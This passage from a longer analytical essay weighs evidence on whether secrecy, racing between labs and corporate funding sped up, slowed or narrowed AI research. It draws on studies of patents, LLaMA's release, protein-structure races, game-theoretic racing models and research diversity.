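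If this explanation is right, access to a result matters more than who owns it. Google has held an American patent on the transformer since 2019, for example, but other developers used the design anyway because Google had also published it. OpenAI has kept GPT-4's training methods secret, so it doesn't need a patent to stop others from copying them. The evidence on patents therefore gives little support to the view that secrecy in AI is harmless.

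### Newcomers and new directions

Openness can also change who does the research. Many biologists study disease in genetically engineered mice, and DuPont controlled the patents on two important ways of making them, called Cre-lox and Onco. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health made agreements with DuPont that gave academics easier access to these mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used difference-in-differences to compare later research on these mice with research on engineered mice that the agreements did not cover.

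Research on the affected mice increased. According to Williams, an early draft put the rise in citations at 20 to 40%, close to her own figure for genes. Much of the increase came from people new to the subject and from work in new directions. The researchers measured novelty partly by counting keywords that had never appeared before in papers citing a particular mouse. New keywords normally become rarer as a mouse gets older, because later papers cover familiar ground, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. After the agreements, a burst of new keywords appeared in papers citing the Cre-lox and Onco mice.

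This is the closest evidence there is for the exploration part of Chollet's complaint. Murray and colleagues also found that scientists created as many new engineered mice as before, so openness did not seem to discourage the people who made them. But academics made many of those mice, for grants and reputation. A company that makes its money selling access to its models has more to lose from openness.

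The American government imposed much stricter secrecy during the Second World War. The patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, many of them in radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. The economist Daniel Gross found that the orders kept the technology out of public view but also held back later inventions that might have built on it. Firms that received orders moved their patenting into other areas, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. The government chose these inventions for their importance to the war, so they were not typical, but the case suggests that a few years of secrecy can change what firms work on long afterwards.

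### How much income would justify secrecy?

These results allow a rough estimate of how much funding a field could lose by being open and still produce more research. Suppose secrecy cuts the research a field gets from each dollar by 25%, the middle of Williams's range. If research output is proportional to spending, the field gains from openness as long as openness reduces its budget by less than 25%. If returns diminish so that output grows with the square root of spending, the field gains as long as it loses less than about 44% of its budget, since the square root of 0.56 is about 0.75.

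Openness would rarely cost a field funded by public grants nearly that much. Frontier AI may be different. Investors have increased the leading companies' budgets many times over since 2020, and if even half of that money depended on keeping GPT-4 and its successors private, the extra funding could have made up for the progress lost to secrecy. Nobody knows how much of the money did. Meta spent enormous sums on models whose weights it gave away, but it could afford to because it earns its money from advertising.

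The 25% figure also comes from genetics, and it measures follow-on research on particular genes while the rest of the field carried on normally. Some scientists who avoided Celera's genes presumably worked on others instead, so the loss to genetics as a whole would have been smaller than the loss on those genes.

### What happened when Meta released LLaMA

The closest AI equivalent to these studies is Habibi's study of LLaMA, a language model whose weights and code Meta offered to researchers on 24 February 2023 under a non-commercial licence. Habibi examined whether the release led to more research or whether people merely switched from an older open model to a better one.

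Papers and patents appear too slowly to answer that, so he counted weekly contributions on GitHub, the website where most programmers store and share code. A contribution is usually a change to a program, but it can also be a review of somebody else's change or a report of a problem. His main group, which excluded Meta's staff, was about 6,400 people who had contributed to the code behind papers on LLMs. LLaMA could have affected other AI researchers too, so he compared this group with about 4,800 contributors to 20 popular projects not directly related to AI. He used a language model to work out from their profiles whether the researchers were in universities or industry.

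In the week after the release, the LLM researchers' activity dropped sharply compared with the other group's. Habibi thinks they were trying out the new model instead of working on their existing projects. Their activity then climbed for five or six weeks and levelled off. The table gives his estimates for the whole period except that first week.

| | All LLM researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
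| Average rise compared with each person's usual activity | 120% | 135% | 89% |
| Extra contributions per person per week | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Extra contributions to public code per person per week | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.27 (not statistically significant) |

Habibi's estimates of the increase range from 40 to 140% across all his methods and time periods. The clear rise in public code came from academics, which makes sense, because people at companies had less need of a free model and fewer reasons to share what they did with it.

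The percentages look more dramatic than the other rows because every person counts equally. Going from one contribution a week to three counts as a 200% rise, as does going from 20 to 60. Habibi also ran a model based on total contributions, which gave 1.133. He does not explain this figure, but it looks like a ratio, which would mean that the total rose by about 13%. That would fit the second row of the table if these researchers usually made about six contributions a week. A 13% increase within a few months would still be impressive for a single release, but it is far less than 120%.

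OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March, only 18 days after LLaMA's release, and a great deal of the excitement about language models in those weeks had nothing to do with Meta. To separate the two, Habibi looked at daily figures from 30 days before LLaMA's release until the day before GPT-4's. The increase was smaller but still statistically significant, and the daily figures show no jump after GPT-4 appeared. But even the short period includes 1 March, when OpenAI began selling programmers cheap access to the model behind ChatGPT, which could also explain the increase. A comparison with contributors to projects outside AI can't rule this out, because they would not have shared the excitement.

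LLM researchers had already been getting busier relative to the others before LLaMA came out, but allowing for that trend hardly changed the estimates. Habibi says he cannot make strong causal claims. He had no data on who used LLaMA, and he aimed to show that releasing a model can stimulate research, not to measure by how much.

More activity also does not necessarily mean more progress, but outsiders did build useful things on LLaMA. Habibi mentions two specialised models, MathCoder and WizardCoder. Their makers reported scores close to or slightly above GPT-4's, MathCoder's on a test of school mathematics and WizardCoder's on a test of programming. LLaMA itself had scored far below GPT-4 on both tests. The case therefore supports Fletcher and Khan's argument for open weights better than it supports Chollet's argument for published methods.

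### Was AI fast because it was open?

The statistician David Donoho makes a much bigger claim for openness in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023). He argues that AI progressed rapidly after about 2012 because researchers shared data, shared code, and competed on public challenges with a fixed score and a leaderboard. With all three in place, a researcher who hears of a new result can download everything, run it within minutes and start trying to beat it. Thousands of people do the same, and each improvement gives the others something to build on. Donoho calls this frictionless reproducibility.

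He thinks that a field needs all three. Entrants in Netflix's contest for better film recommendations, which ended in 2009, had the same data and a leaderboard but did not have to share their code, so others could not easily build on it. In much medical research, the patients' data are private. If scientists share data and code but have no agreed task, they have nothing to compete on, and the work lacks focus.

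Donoho concludes from this that AI could not have made such progress within a decade without the three habits. He also concludes that if neural networks had not taken off in 2012, or the transformer in 2017, the field would probably still have made many striking advances, because the same effort and billions of dollars would have improved other methods. He adds that another kind of network, easier to explain and cheaper to run, has since matched AlexNet's leap in performance. If somebody had entered it in the 2012 contest, the industry might have grown up around it instead.

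The history of code sharing does not fit the first claim very well. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. In 2014, two years after AlexNet, 68% of the papers that reported experiments used open data, but only 13% shared their code. Until about 2017, more papers shared neither code nor data than shared both. Neural networks had already transformed image recognition and translation by then, which suggests that fast progress did not require frictionless sharing.

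Donoho could reply that an average is misleading because a few widely copied programs accounted for most of the progress. Krizhevsky, for instance, published the code he used to train networks like AlexNet. Donoho gives an example from biology, a package called Seurat for analysing the activity of genes in individual cells, which quickly became almost compulsory among the scientists he worked with. He studied some of its competitors and concluded that Seurat had won because it was the easiest to pick up and reuse. This supports openness, but it also gives some reason to worry that a field in which code is easy to copy may settle on whatever is most convenient.

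A harder test of openness came when most of the leading laboratories stopped sharing their best models. In 2023, after they had stopped, Donoho expected the advantage they got from size to be temporary. He thought training costs could not grow another hundredfold and open researchers worldwide would catch up. Instead, the companies kept finding the money, and their models improved at least as fast as before. At the end of 2026, the most capable models were still closed, and the best open-weight ones were a few months behind.

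A frontier lab can advance quickly without sharing its research, but the field might advance more slowly if nobody shared. The closed laboratories read what universities, Meta and the Chinese companies publish, hire people trained on open tools, and compare their models on public benchmarks. They benefit from the exchange that Donoho describes but contribute little to it. Their spending also rose steeply over the same years, which could easily have hidden any slowdown caused by secrecy.

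### More open and more closed at once

Outside the frontier labs, AI research has become much more open. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, while the number of papers grew tenfold. Much of the improvement came before conferences introduced checklists asking authors how others could reproduce their work, so researchers seem to have changed their habits largely on their own.

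They also estimate that the share of papers whose results other people could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. They got these figures by applying success rates from an earlier study to every year, without rerunning any experiments. In that study, other researchers reproduced 6 of 7 papers with open code and data, and 5 of 15 with open data alone. A percentage based on seven papers is very rough, but an increase is believable because code removes a lot of guesswork.

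Frontier AI developers have been moving away from openness. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that its researchers needed approval from more internal reviewers to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a group led by Stanford researchers, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as their training data, their compute and how people use their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect changes to the index, which added companies and revised its questions that year. But the companies were most secretive about their training data and compute, which are among the things other laboratories would most like to know.

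Both trends can be true because they describe different work. Coakley and colleagues examined published papers, so their figures leave out any discovery a company keeps to itself. A field could score 100% on their measure even if a few companies kept its most important results private. The number of open papers also doesn't measure how useful they are to someone building a large model.

If outsiders only read DeepMind's papers, a six-month embargo delays them by six months. The delays add up when groups build on each other's work. Attention came from a university group in Montreal, Google's researchers built the transformer on it, and OpenAI built GPT on the transformer. If Montreal and Google had each waited six months before publishing, OpenAI would have started a year later. In practice the delay would be shorter, because researchers work on many things at once and often hear about results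 before they appear.

Williams's estimate gives a very rough idea of the possible loss to the whole field. If secrecy had slowed all AI research by 20 to 30% from March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4, AI would have been between nine months and just over a year behind by December 2026. The loss could be larger, because OpenAI is more secretive than Celera, which at least let people view its data. But it is probably smaller, because each company can use its own secrets, much research does not depend on them, and rivals often work them out within months. This evidence makes a delay of several months plausible, but not one of five to ten years since 2020, unless more openness would have led to a completely different kind of machine.

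### Short-run and long-run effects

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected more openness to have mostly good effects in the short run, because letting everybody use an existing program or idea costs almost nothing. In the long run, openness also affects how much companies invest and how closely they compete. If everyone shares their code and science, several groups may approach very advanced AI almost level with each other, and none of them could then stop to make its system safer without falling behind. In at least one formal model, however, full openness slows a race. Bostrom thought that sharing safety methods was probably good in both the short and the long run.

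Most of the evidence for openness is about the short run in his sense. The mice already existed when the NIH made its agreements, and LLaMA already existed when Habibi began to count. Such studies measure what people do with a tool once they can get it, but can't show whether anybody would have paid to develop the next one. Celera is a partial exception, because the benefits of the profit motive may have outweighed the harm from the restrictions in that case.

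Meta's later behaviour suggests that the long-run problem is real. After LLaMA, the company released stronger models under looser terms, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models were good for Meta and for the world. But in July 2025, while spending heavily to catch up with OpenAI and Google, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

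## Does racing make research faster, worse or both?

Rivalry can make companies more secretive, but it may also affect research more directly, by making people hurry. A team that fears coming second has a reason to work faster and to skip checks. Both effects are hard to measure in AI, which has no public record of how long most projects took and no agreed score for how carefully people did them, but structural biology has such a record and such a score.

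### Protein structures in a hurry

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They usually grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and build a model of the molecule that fits the resulting pattern. They then deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that lists the same quality measures for every entry.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used this database to test the theory that a scientist who spends longer on a project gets a better result but runs a greater risk that someone else will publish first. Important projects attract more competitors, so the theory predicts that scientists will rush these projects the most and produce their lowest-quality work on them.

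Hill and Stein examined the first deposited structure for each of 20,434 proteins. They estimated each protein's importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite a paper on its structure in the paper's first three years. They based the predictions on what scientists knew before they started work on the structure, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. The predictions are rough, explaining about 18% of the variation in actual citations. The table compares a protein at the 90th percentile of importance with one at the 10th.

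| | How Hill and Stein measured it | Result for the more important protein |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Whether a second team had already deposited the same structure when the first team's became public | About a 10% chance of a race, against 6% |
| Speed | Time from the X-ray measurements to the deposit | About two and a half months faster, or 11% |
| Quality | An index of how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits measurements held back to test it, and how many of its bond angles look wrong | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

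A fall of 0.7 standard deviations would take an average structure down to roughly the bottom quarter.

Differences in difficulty probably explain little of the quality gap between important proteins and others. Adjusting for the size of the molecule, a good guide to difficulty, shrank the gap by only a tenth. The gap also appeared among projects by the same senior scientist, so it doesn't come only from careless people choosing famous proteins.

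The best check uses scientists who had less reason to race. Since the early 2000s, publicly funded structural-genomics groups have worked through large numbers of proteins to cover as many shapes as possible. Only 19% of their structures came with a published paper, compared with 83% of everyone else's. On unimportant proteins, the structural-genomics groups and other teams did about equally good work. On important ones, the structural-genomics groups slowed down a little, while the other teams sped up and the quality of their work fell further. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which they estimate made work on important proteins a little over four months (about 20%) faster and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They think the true loss of quality may be larger, because the structural-genomics groups probably cared about credit too.

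The groups that raced less were also much faster, taking an average of 0.6 years from measurement to deposit, compared with 1.7 for the others. Their proteins were somewhat simpler, but the main reason seems to be that they seldom wrote papers, while other scientists usually held back a structure until they had a draft ready. Competition for credit therefore made people hurry to write papers, but waiting for those papers delayed the release of the data.

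Many of the scientists who rushed worked at universities. Moving AI research from companies to universities would not by itself stop the racing, because academics compete for credit much as companies compete for customers.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told some of them, at random, that another team was almost certainly doing the same thing. Those scientists expected to finish in 11 months, while those who thought they were alone expected to take 17. The threat of a rival lowered a score for the checks they planned to make by only 3.4%, although the fall was larger for repeating key experiments. Perhaps hurrying harms quality less than the database suggests, or perhaps people don't like to admit that they would skip checks. Answers were broadly similar in nine other fields, which included ecology, optics and social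 psychology but not computer science.

### What a rushed structure costs

A rough structure is often enough to show what a protein does. Designing a drug to fit the protein requires more detail, and about 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories fell short of a commonly cited standard for that purpose.

Other scientists later improved many of the rushed structures. When Hill and Stein counted the best version of each structure ever deposited, they found that about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing had been recovered. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required a new crystal and a new experiment. At about $120,000 a structure, they estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. The upper figure is surely too high, because it attributes every repeated structure to racing.

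So racing produced the first version of a structure a few months sooner, but people who needed a good version sometimes waited years longer. Whether racing made research faster depends on what they wanted the structure for.

Rushing does less harm when others can build on unfinished work. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, who published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 kinds of bird in 1960. If he had rushed out a survey of half as many, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work. In AI, too, others can extend a hastily written program or a half-finished dataset, but a laboratory that discovers a serious flaw in its training data after months of training may have to start again.

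### How bad is it to come second?

People hurry because they expect to lose something by coming second. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the same database to find 1,611 races in which both teams had finished before either structure became public. The losing team's paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner's, which still gave it 44% of the two papers' combined citations.

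Scientists expect losing a race to hurt them much more than it does. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who guessed on average that a beaten paper would lose 59% of its citations. They put the chance of being beaten between submitting a paper and publishing it at 27%, when it was about 3%. Some of the rushing may therefore come from a mistaken belief, and better information could reduce it without changing who pays for the research. The fear has some basis, though, since scientists who lost a race received 20% fewer citations for their later work, and newcomers received 34% fewer.

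Coming second may hurt an AI company more, because customers and investors could go to the winner. But Anthropic launched its chatbot Claude several months after ChatGPT and still became one of the leading AI companies.

### Is AI like structural biology?

Hill and Stein give three conditions for the same thing to happen in another field. Researchers must agree beforehand about which projects are important, those who come second must lose out, and extra time must reliably improve the work. AI easily meets the first condition, because public benchmarks give many teams the same target. It meets the third less clearly, because extra time improves testing and checking but won't fix an experiment based on a bad idea.

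AI also lacks an agreed measure of quality, so anyone repeating Hill and Stein's study in AI would first have to create one. The Protein Data Bank's scores reflect how well scientists did the work, regardless of the protein's importance. A benchmark score reflects how well a model did on a test, and it can be high even if the comparison was unfair or nobody understands the result. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that many things besides a method's merit can make it look superior, and that social and political pressures affect which benchmarks become standard.

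If racing has shortened AI projects by the same 11 to 20% since ChatGPT came out four years ago, the work would have taken between four and a half and five years without the hurry. That difference of six months to a year is much smaller than the extra decade or two that Hassabis had in mind, so most of his delay would have to come from smaller budgets or deliberate caution. The calculation leaves out the money that the race attracted, which probably sped up research more than the hurry did.

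### Gan's three laboratories

An economist can also work out how much companies should be expected to hurry, given what they stand to gain. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, does this for a future period that begins when AI can do the work of AI engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The model has four parts:

1. Each lab divides its compute between customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable. Safety gets a fixed 5%, and the lab chooses how much goes to capability. Four times as much compute doubles the pace of research, and better models speed it up further.
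2. More capable models are more dangerous, and training a stronger one adds a danger of its own. Safety knowledge builds up month by month and reduces both. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them hoped to gain.
3. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A lead of one year multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.
4. Each lab picks the research share that suits it best, given what the others do.

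Gan then asks when a lab would accept one more month of delay. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, a running total in which 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule slowed every lab equally, no lab's chance of winning the prize would change, and the only loss would come from waiting, which he sets at 0.25% a month. The labs as a group should therefore accept the delay if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025.

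A lab that decides alone wants a much bigger reduction:

> Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly loss from waiting, κ is how strongly a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs, r at 0.0025, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the sum is 0.0075 plus 0.075, or about 0.083, which is 33 times the figure under a common rule. The first term is larger than r because each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. The second term, which is ten times as large as the first, comes from the prize.

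| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% in the table from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted κ until three racing labs chose to spend half their compute on research. Of the two lengths, only the 69 months is a result, and it depends on the other assumptions, so the table doesn't establish that racing makes AI research almost four times as fast. The model shows how a prize for speed could make every lab go faster than the labs would choose together, but it can't be used to measure how much competition between companies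 sped up AI between 2022 and 2026.

Gan's model also isn't evidence that slower research leads to better understanding, because it assumes this. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate each month, so a slower lab has more of it at every stage. When Gan removes this growth, neither the racing labs nor the common rule would slow research at all.

### Why half the research costs only four months

If a lab in the model halves its research share, from 50% to 25% of its compute, it finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. The pace of research depends on the square root of compute, so half the compute gives 71% of the pace. With a fixed supply of chips, the work would therefore take 25.5 months. But Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months, which doubles the pace every year, and the slower lab does more of its work later, when it has more chips. The new finishing time T, in months,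 satisfies

> 2^(T/12) − 1 = √2 × (2^(18/12) − 1)

which gives 22.1.

This is also why the common rule has to cut research almost to nothing to stretch the period to 69 months. Growing compute would also have limited how much moderate caution slowed research in the past, provided that the cautious companies had kept buying chips as fast.

However, one lab can't do much to slow the others. If it alone adopts the common rule's tiny research share, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, compared with 6% when the rule binds everyone.

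### Openness as a brake

Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab published its findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace they would have chosen together, even without any rule. No lab could get ahead, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Because all the labs would be building on the same findings, each lab's research would also add to the danger everywhere, and the lab would take all of that danger into account instead of a third.

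Chollet, Fletcher and Khan want openness partly because they expect it to speed research up. Gan reaches the opposite conclusion because his model leaves out the benefit they have in mind, which is that sharing saves labs from repeating each other's work. In the model, three labs that share everything advance no faster than a single lab with the same research share. If sharing did reduce repeated work, openness would have one effect that speeds research up and another that slows it down, and the model gives no way to tell which would be stronger. Gan adds that real publication comes late, leaves things out and helps foreign rivals, so some racing would continue despite it.

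In an older model, a different kind of openness can be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its ability minus the precautions it takes, and the highest score wins. The winner's precautions determine the chance that its AI causes a disaster. If ability and precautions matter equally, each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

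If the two teams learn how able they both are, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival knows it has to cut corners to stay ahead. In most cases, more teams, more hostility and more information about who is ahead increase the danger. Companies that publish benchmark scores but keep their methods secret reveal roughly the information that does harm in this model and withhold the information that would slow the race in Gan's model.

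### How careful is AI research?

Complaints about hasty AI research are older than ChatGPT. One common fault is that researchers tune their own method carefully and hardly tune the one they compare it with. In 2017 Gábor Melis and two colleagues at DeepMind gave the LSTM, a design then 20 years old, as much tuning as several newer designs for predicting text, and it outperformed them. In 2019 Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined 18 neural-network methods for recommending products, all from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple older methods often beat six of those seven. Such faults can mislead a field and slow it down, because other researchers spend time building on improvements that were never real.

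Another fault is data leakage, in which information about the right answers slips into a model's training. If scans of the same patient appear in both the training set and the test set, a model can score well by recognising the patient rather than the disease. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews from 17 fields in which leakage had affected 294 papers, some of which reached wildly overoptimistic conclusions. By May 2024 their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The real number is probably higher, since most of the reviewers read the papers without checking the code, as Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 preprint points out.

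These totals don't give an error rate for AI research, because the papers are by scientists who use machine learning as a tool in other subjects, and the totals come from reviews that looked for errors. If anything, they are evidence against blaming the race between AI companies, since people in dozens of other fields made the same kind of mistake without being in that race.

Published mistakes can also last a long time. *Position* (2025), which calls for machine-learning conferences to set up a track for refutations, says that misleading and even fraudulent papers sometimes pass review and occasionally win praise. The conferences have no official way to correct these papers, so critics turn to informal channels, where their criticism isn't properly reviewed either. Meanwhile, whole fields can "putter around under the illusion of progress".

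### Do rivals catch each other's mistakes?

People who favour competition reply that rivals have a strong reason to expose each other's errors. For example, DeepMind, OpenAI's main competitor, corrected OpenAI's rule for balancing network size against the amount of training text. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI checked DeepMind's paper and found a mistake in one of its three methods of estimating the new rule, although the main conclusion still held.

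Competitors also have an interest in exposing inflated scores. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and companies advertise their rankings on it. In April 2025, researchers from Cohere, a smaller AI company, and several universities reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Scores vary partly by chance, so the best of 27 will usually look better than it is. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

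None of these cases shows that racing makes research more reliable overall. Most laboratories had followed OpenAI's rule for two years before DeepMind corrected it. A company gains by exposing a rival's inflated score, but if it finds a flaw in a rival's method, it may gain more by keeping quiet and avoiding the flaw in its own models. DeepMind published its correction in 2022, before it began to hold back papers of strategic value.

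Rivals and outsiders can correct only the research they can see. DeepMind had not released the data behind its rule, so Epoch AI's researchers had to reconstruct it from a graph in the paper. Rivals and outsiders can test a finished model like GPT-4, but they can't check the research that went into it.

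## Has company money narrowed the range of ideas, and at what cost?

Competition can affect what researchers work on as well as how fast they work. Chollet's second reason for thinking that OpenAI had set AI back was that nearly everyone had moved to one approach, LLMs. If so, research has narrowed, meaning that the field pursues a smaller variety of topics and methods. Narrowing isn't always a loss, because a field that has found a good method should use it. Chollet's argument therefore holds only if variety fell and this slowed progress.

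### Did the variety fall?

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) examined AI papers posted in a large public archive up to August 2020. Their software grouped words that often appear together, which gave them 557 topics, such as medical scans and online advertising. They measured variety in three ways. Balance is high when papers are spread evenly over the topics. The Weitzman measure is high when the topics differ a lot from one another, however few papers each has. If 99% of papers were about one topic and the rest covered a hundred unrelated ones, the field would have poor balance but could still have a high Weitzman score. The Rao-Stirling measure combines balance with how much the topics differ.

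Balance and the Rao-Stirling measure both rose strongly after 2012, when deep learning (neural networks with many layers) began to spread quickly, and then stayed flat from 2017. The Weitzman measure mostly rose earlier and then levelled off. So AI research became more varied in the first years of heavy company investment, and then stopped diversifying. Klinger and colleagues see signs of a decline in some versions of their analysis, but most of their curves show a plateau.

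When Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 papers, those with a company author covered less varied topics than those without one, on all three measures. Companies wrote more about language, images, advertising and GPUs, while universities wrote more about health, ethics and law. The gap is less clear between individual organisations. Among 188 with at least 75 AI papers each, companies again tended to be narrower for their size, but only 3 of the 12 estimates for balance and Rao-Stirling were statistically significant. The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley.

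Companies may have influenced those universities. About 60% of the companies' papers had a university co-author, and the four universities just named were among their most frequent partners. Company papers also received about twice as many citations as others. But companies may have chosen partners who already shared their interests, and Klinger and colleagues say their analysis can't establish causation. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, found a similar pattern in a sample of about 9,000 papers that came with code. Teams with both university and company researchers chose questions and ways of working closer to those of companies, while purely academic teams, which still wrote most of the papers, remained different.

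*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025), a newer study, reports rather mild results despite its alarming title. It used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences to identify who funded the work. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The table compares what the papers from 2018 to 2022 cited.

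| Funding acknowledged | Citations that went to the ten most-cited fields | Average age of the work cited |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 77% | 4.79 years |
| Public or non-profit | 75% | 4.92 years |
| None | 72% | 5.03 years |

Company-funded papers cited more recent work, but only by about three months. They also cited other company-funded papers about 2% more than the average paper did, which Gnewuch and colleagues call insularity. But publicly funded papers and unfunded papers were both even more insular.

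All these figures predate the event Chollet complains about, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Klinger and colleagues' data end in 2020 and Gnewuch and colleagues' in 2022. ChatGPT can't have caused a plateau that began in 2017. Variety may well have fallen since ChatGPT's release, and most people in the field would probably say it has, but these studies can't show whether it has or by how much.

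### A government contest

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace the narrowing to a public funder in the 1980s. They interviewed 45 people, including former government officials, and counted papers from 14 leading conferences.

For three decades ARPA, later renamed DARPA, had given a few laboratories large grants with few conditions. The researchers developed many theories of intelligence but had no agreed way to tell which were working, and by the late 1980s the funding was running out. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Each team would write a program to transcribe recordings it had not processed before. The team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

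In the first contest, in 1987, a team from Carnegie Mellon entered a program built on hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a statistical model that learned from recordings. BBN's model won narrowly, though linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". Five more teams took part the next year, and the statistical approach won easily.

Koch and Peterson think contests like this made AI's later rapid advances possible. Newcomers had a clear target, funders could see what they had paid for, and researchers could make progress without first agreeing on a theory. But the contests rewarded only accuracy, so a method that was easier to explain or needed less data gained nothing unless it also scored higher. The safest way to get a good score was to slightly improve the current winner. Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture, comparing it to farmland planted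 with a single crop, which can be very productive but loses its diversity.

A public agency therefore created part of the problem well before companies dominated. But benchmarks were not the only cause. For about 25 years after the first contest, several families of methods were popular at different times, including decision trees, support vector machines (which sort examples by finding the best boundary between groups) and neural networks. No family was far ahead on accuracy, and theory and data requirements still mattered in journals. The variety shrank after AlexNet showed in 2012 that neural networks kept improving with more data and more chips, which the other methods couldn't exploit nearly as well.

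From that point, Koch and Peterson blame companies more. Google and Facebook had the data and the computers, and bigger networks reliably brought them improvements. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that a real intellectual breakthrough was "really unpredictable", whereas adding data and computation at least guaranteed some gain.

One detail in their count of papers weakens the case for a large loss. Between 2013 and 2018, papers on deep learning multiplied while papers on the other methods stayed at about the same level, so those methods lost share but people didn't stop working on them. Chollet's own numbers also weaken it. If the field really grew a thousandfold between 2015 and 2024, and only 1% of researchers in 2024 worked on something other than LLMs, that 1% would still have been ten times the size of the whole field in 2015. Those researchers might have had trouble getting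 chips, jobs or readers, but it is hard to argue that nobody was left to explore other ideas.

### Ideas that suit the chips

Researchers also abandon ideas that run badly on the computers they have. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

Her main example is neural networks. Training one consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. Ordinary processors are slow at this because they work through instructions largely in sequence and must keep fetching data from memory, whereas GPUs do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Engineers had built special chips for neural networks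 in the 1980s and 1990s, but these had too few buyers to stay on the market, while GPUs had buyers who wanted to play video games.

Software also helped symbolic AI succeed at a time when most AI research was academic and governments paid for much of it. Until the mid-1990s, most AI students learned LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suited logic but were awkward for neural networks.

Chip makers design for methods that already have customers because a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, according to Hooker. She gives the example of capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to cope better with objects seen from different angles. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported that the design's unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but terribly on GPUs and Google's own AI chips.

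This doesn't show that capsule networks would have beaten their rivals on better-suited chips, and Hooker admits that such counterfactuals are hard to model. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that the lottery can also speed a field up by concentrating effort on ideas that people can use immediately. It gives text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage at once and then refines it instead of writing one word after another, as an example of an idea that may be losing out. But Google demonstrated a text-diffusion model in May 2025, and many such models contain a transformer. A field that looks narrow in its network designs can therefore still look fairly varied in what its networks learn to do.

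Universities bought the same GPUs as companies, so the success of their ideas would have depended on the available hardware in much the same way. Without company money, the field might have kept developing more ideas in theory, but most of them would still have had to run on hardware designed for games. Researchers also have some influence on which hardware gets built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write methods and software for chips that don't exist yet, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them.

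### How sharing results can kill a good idea

A field can also drop a good method through bad luck. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a simple model to show that this can happen more often when scientists share everything they find.

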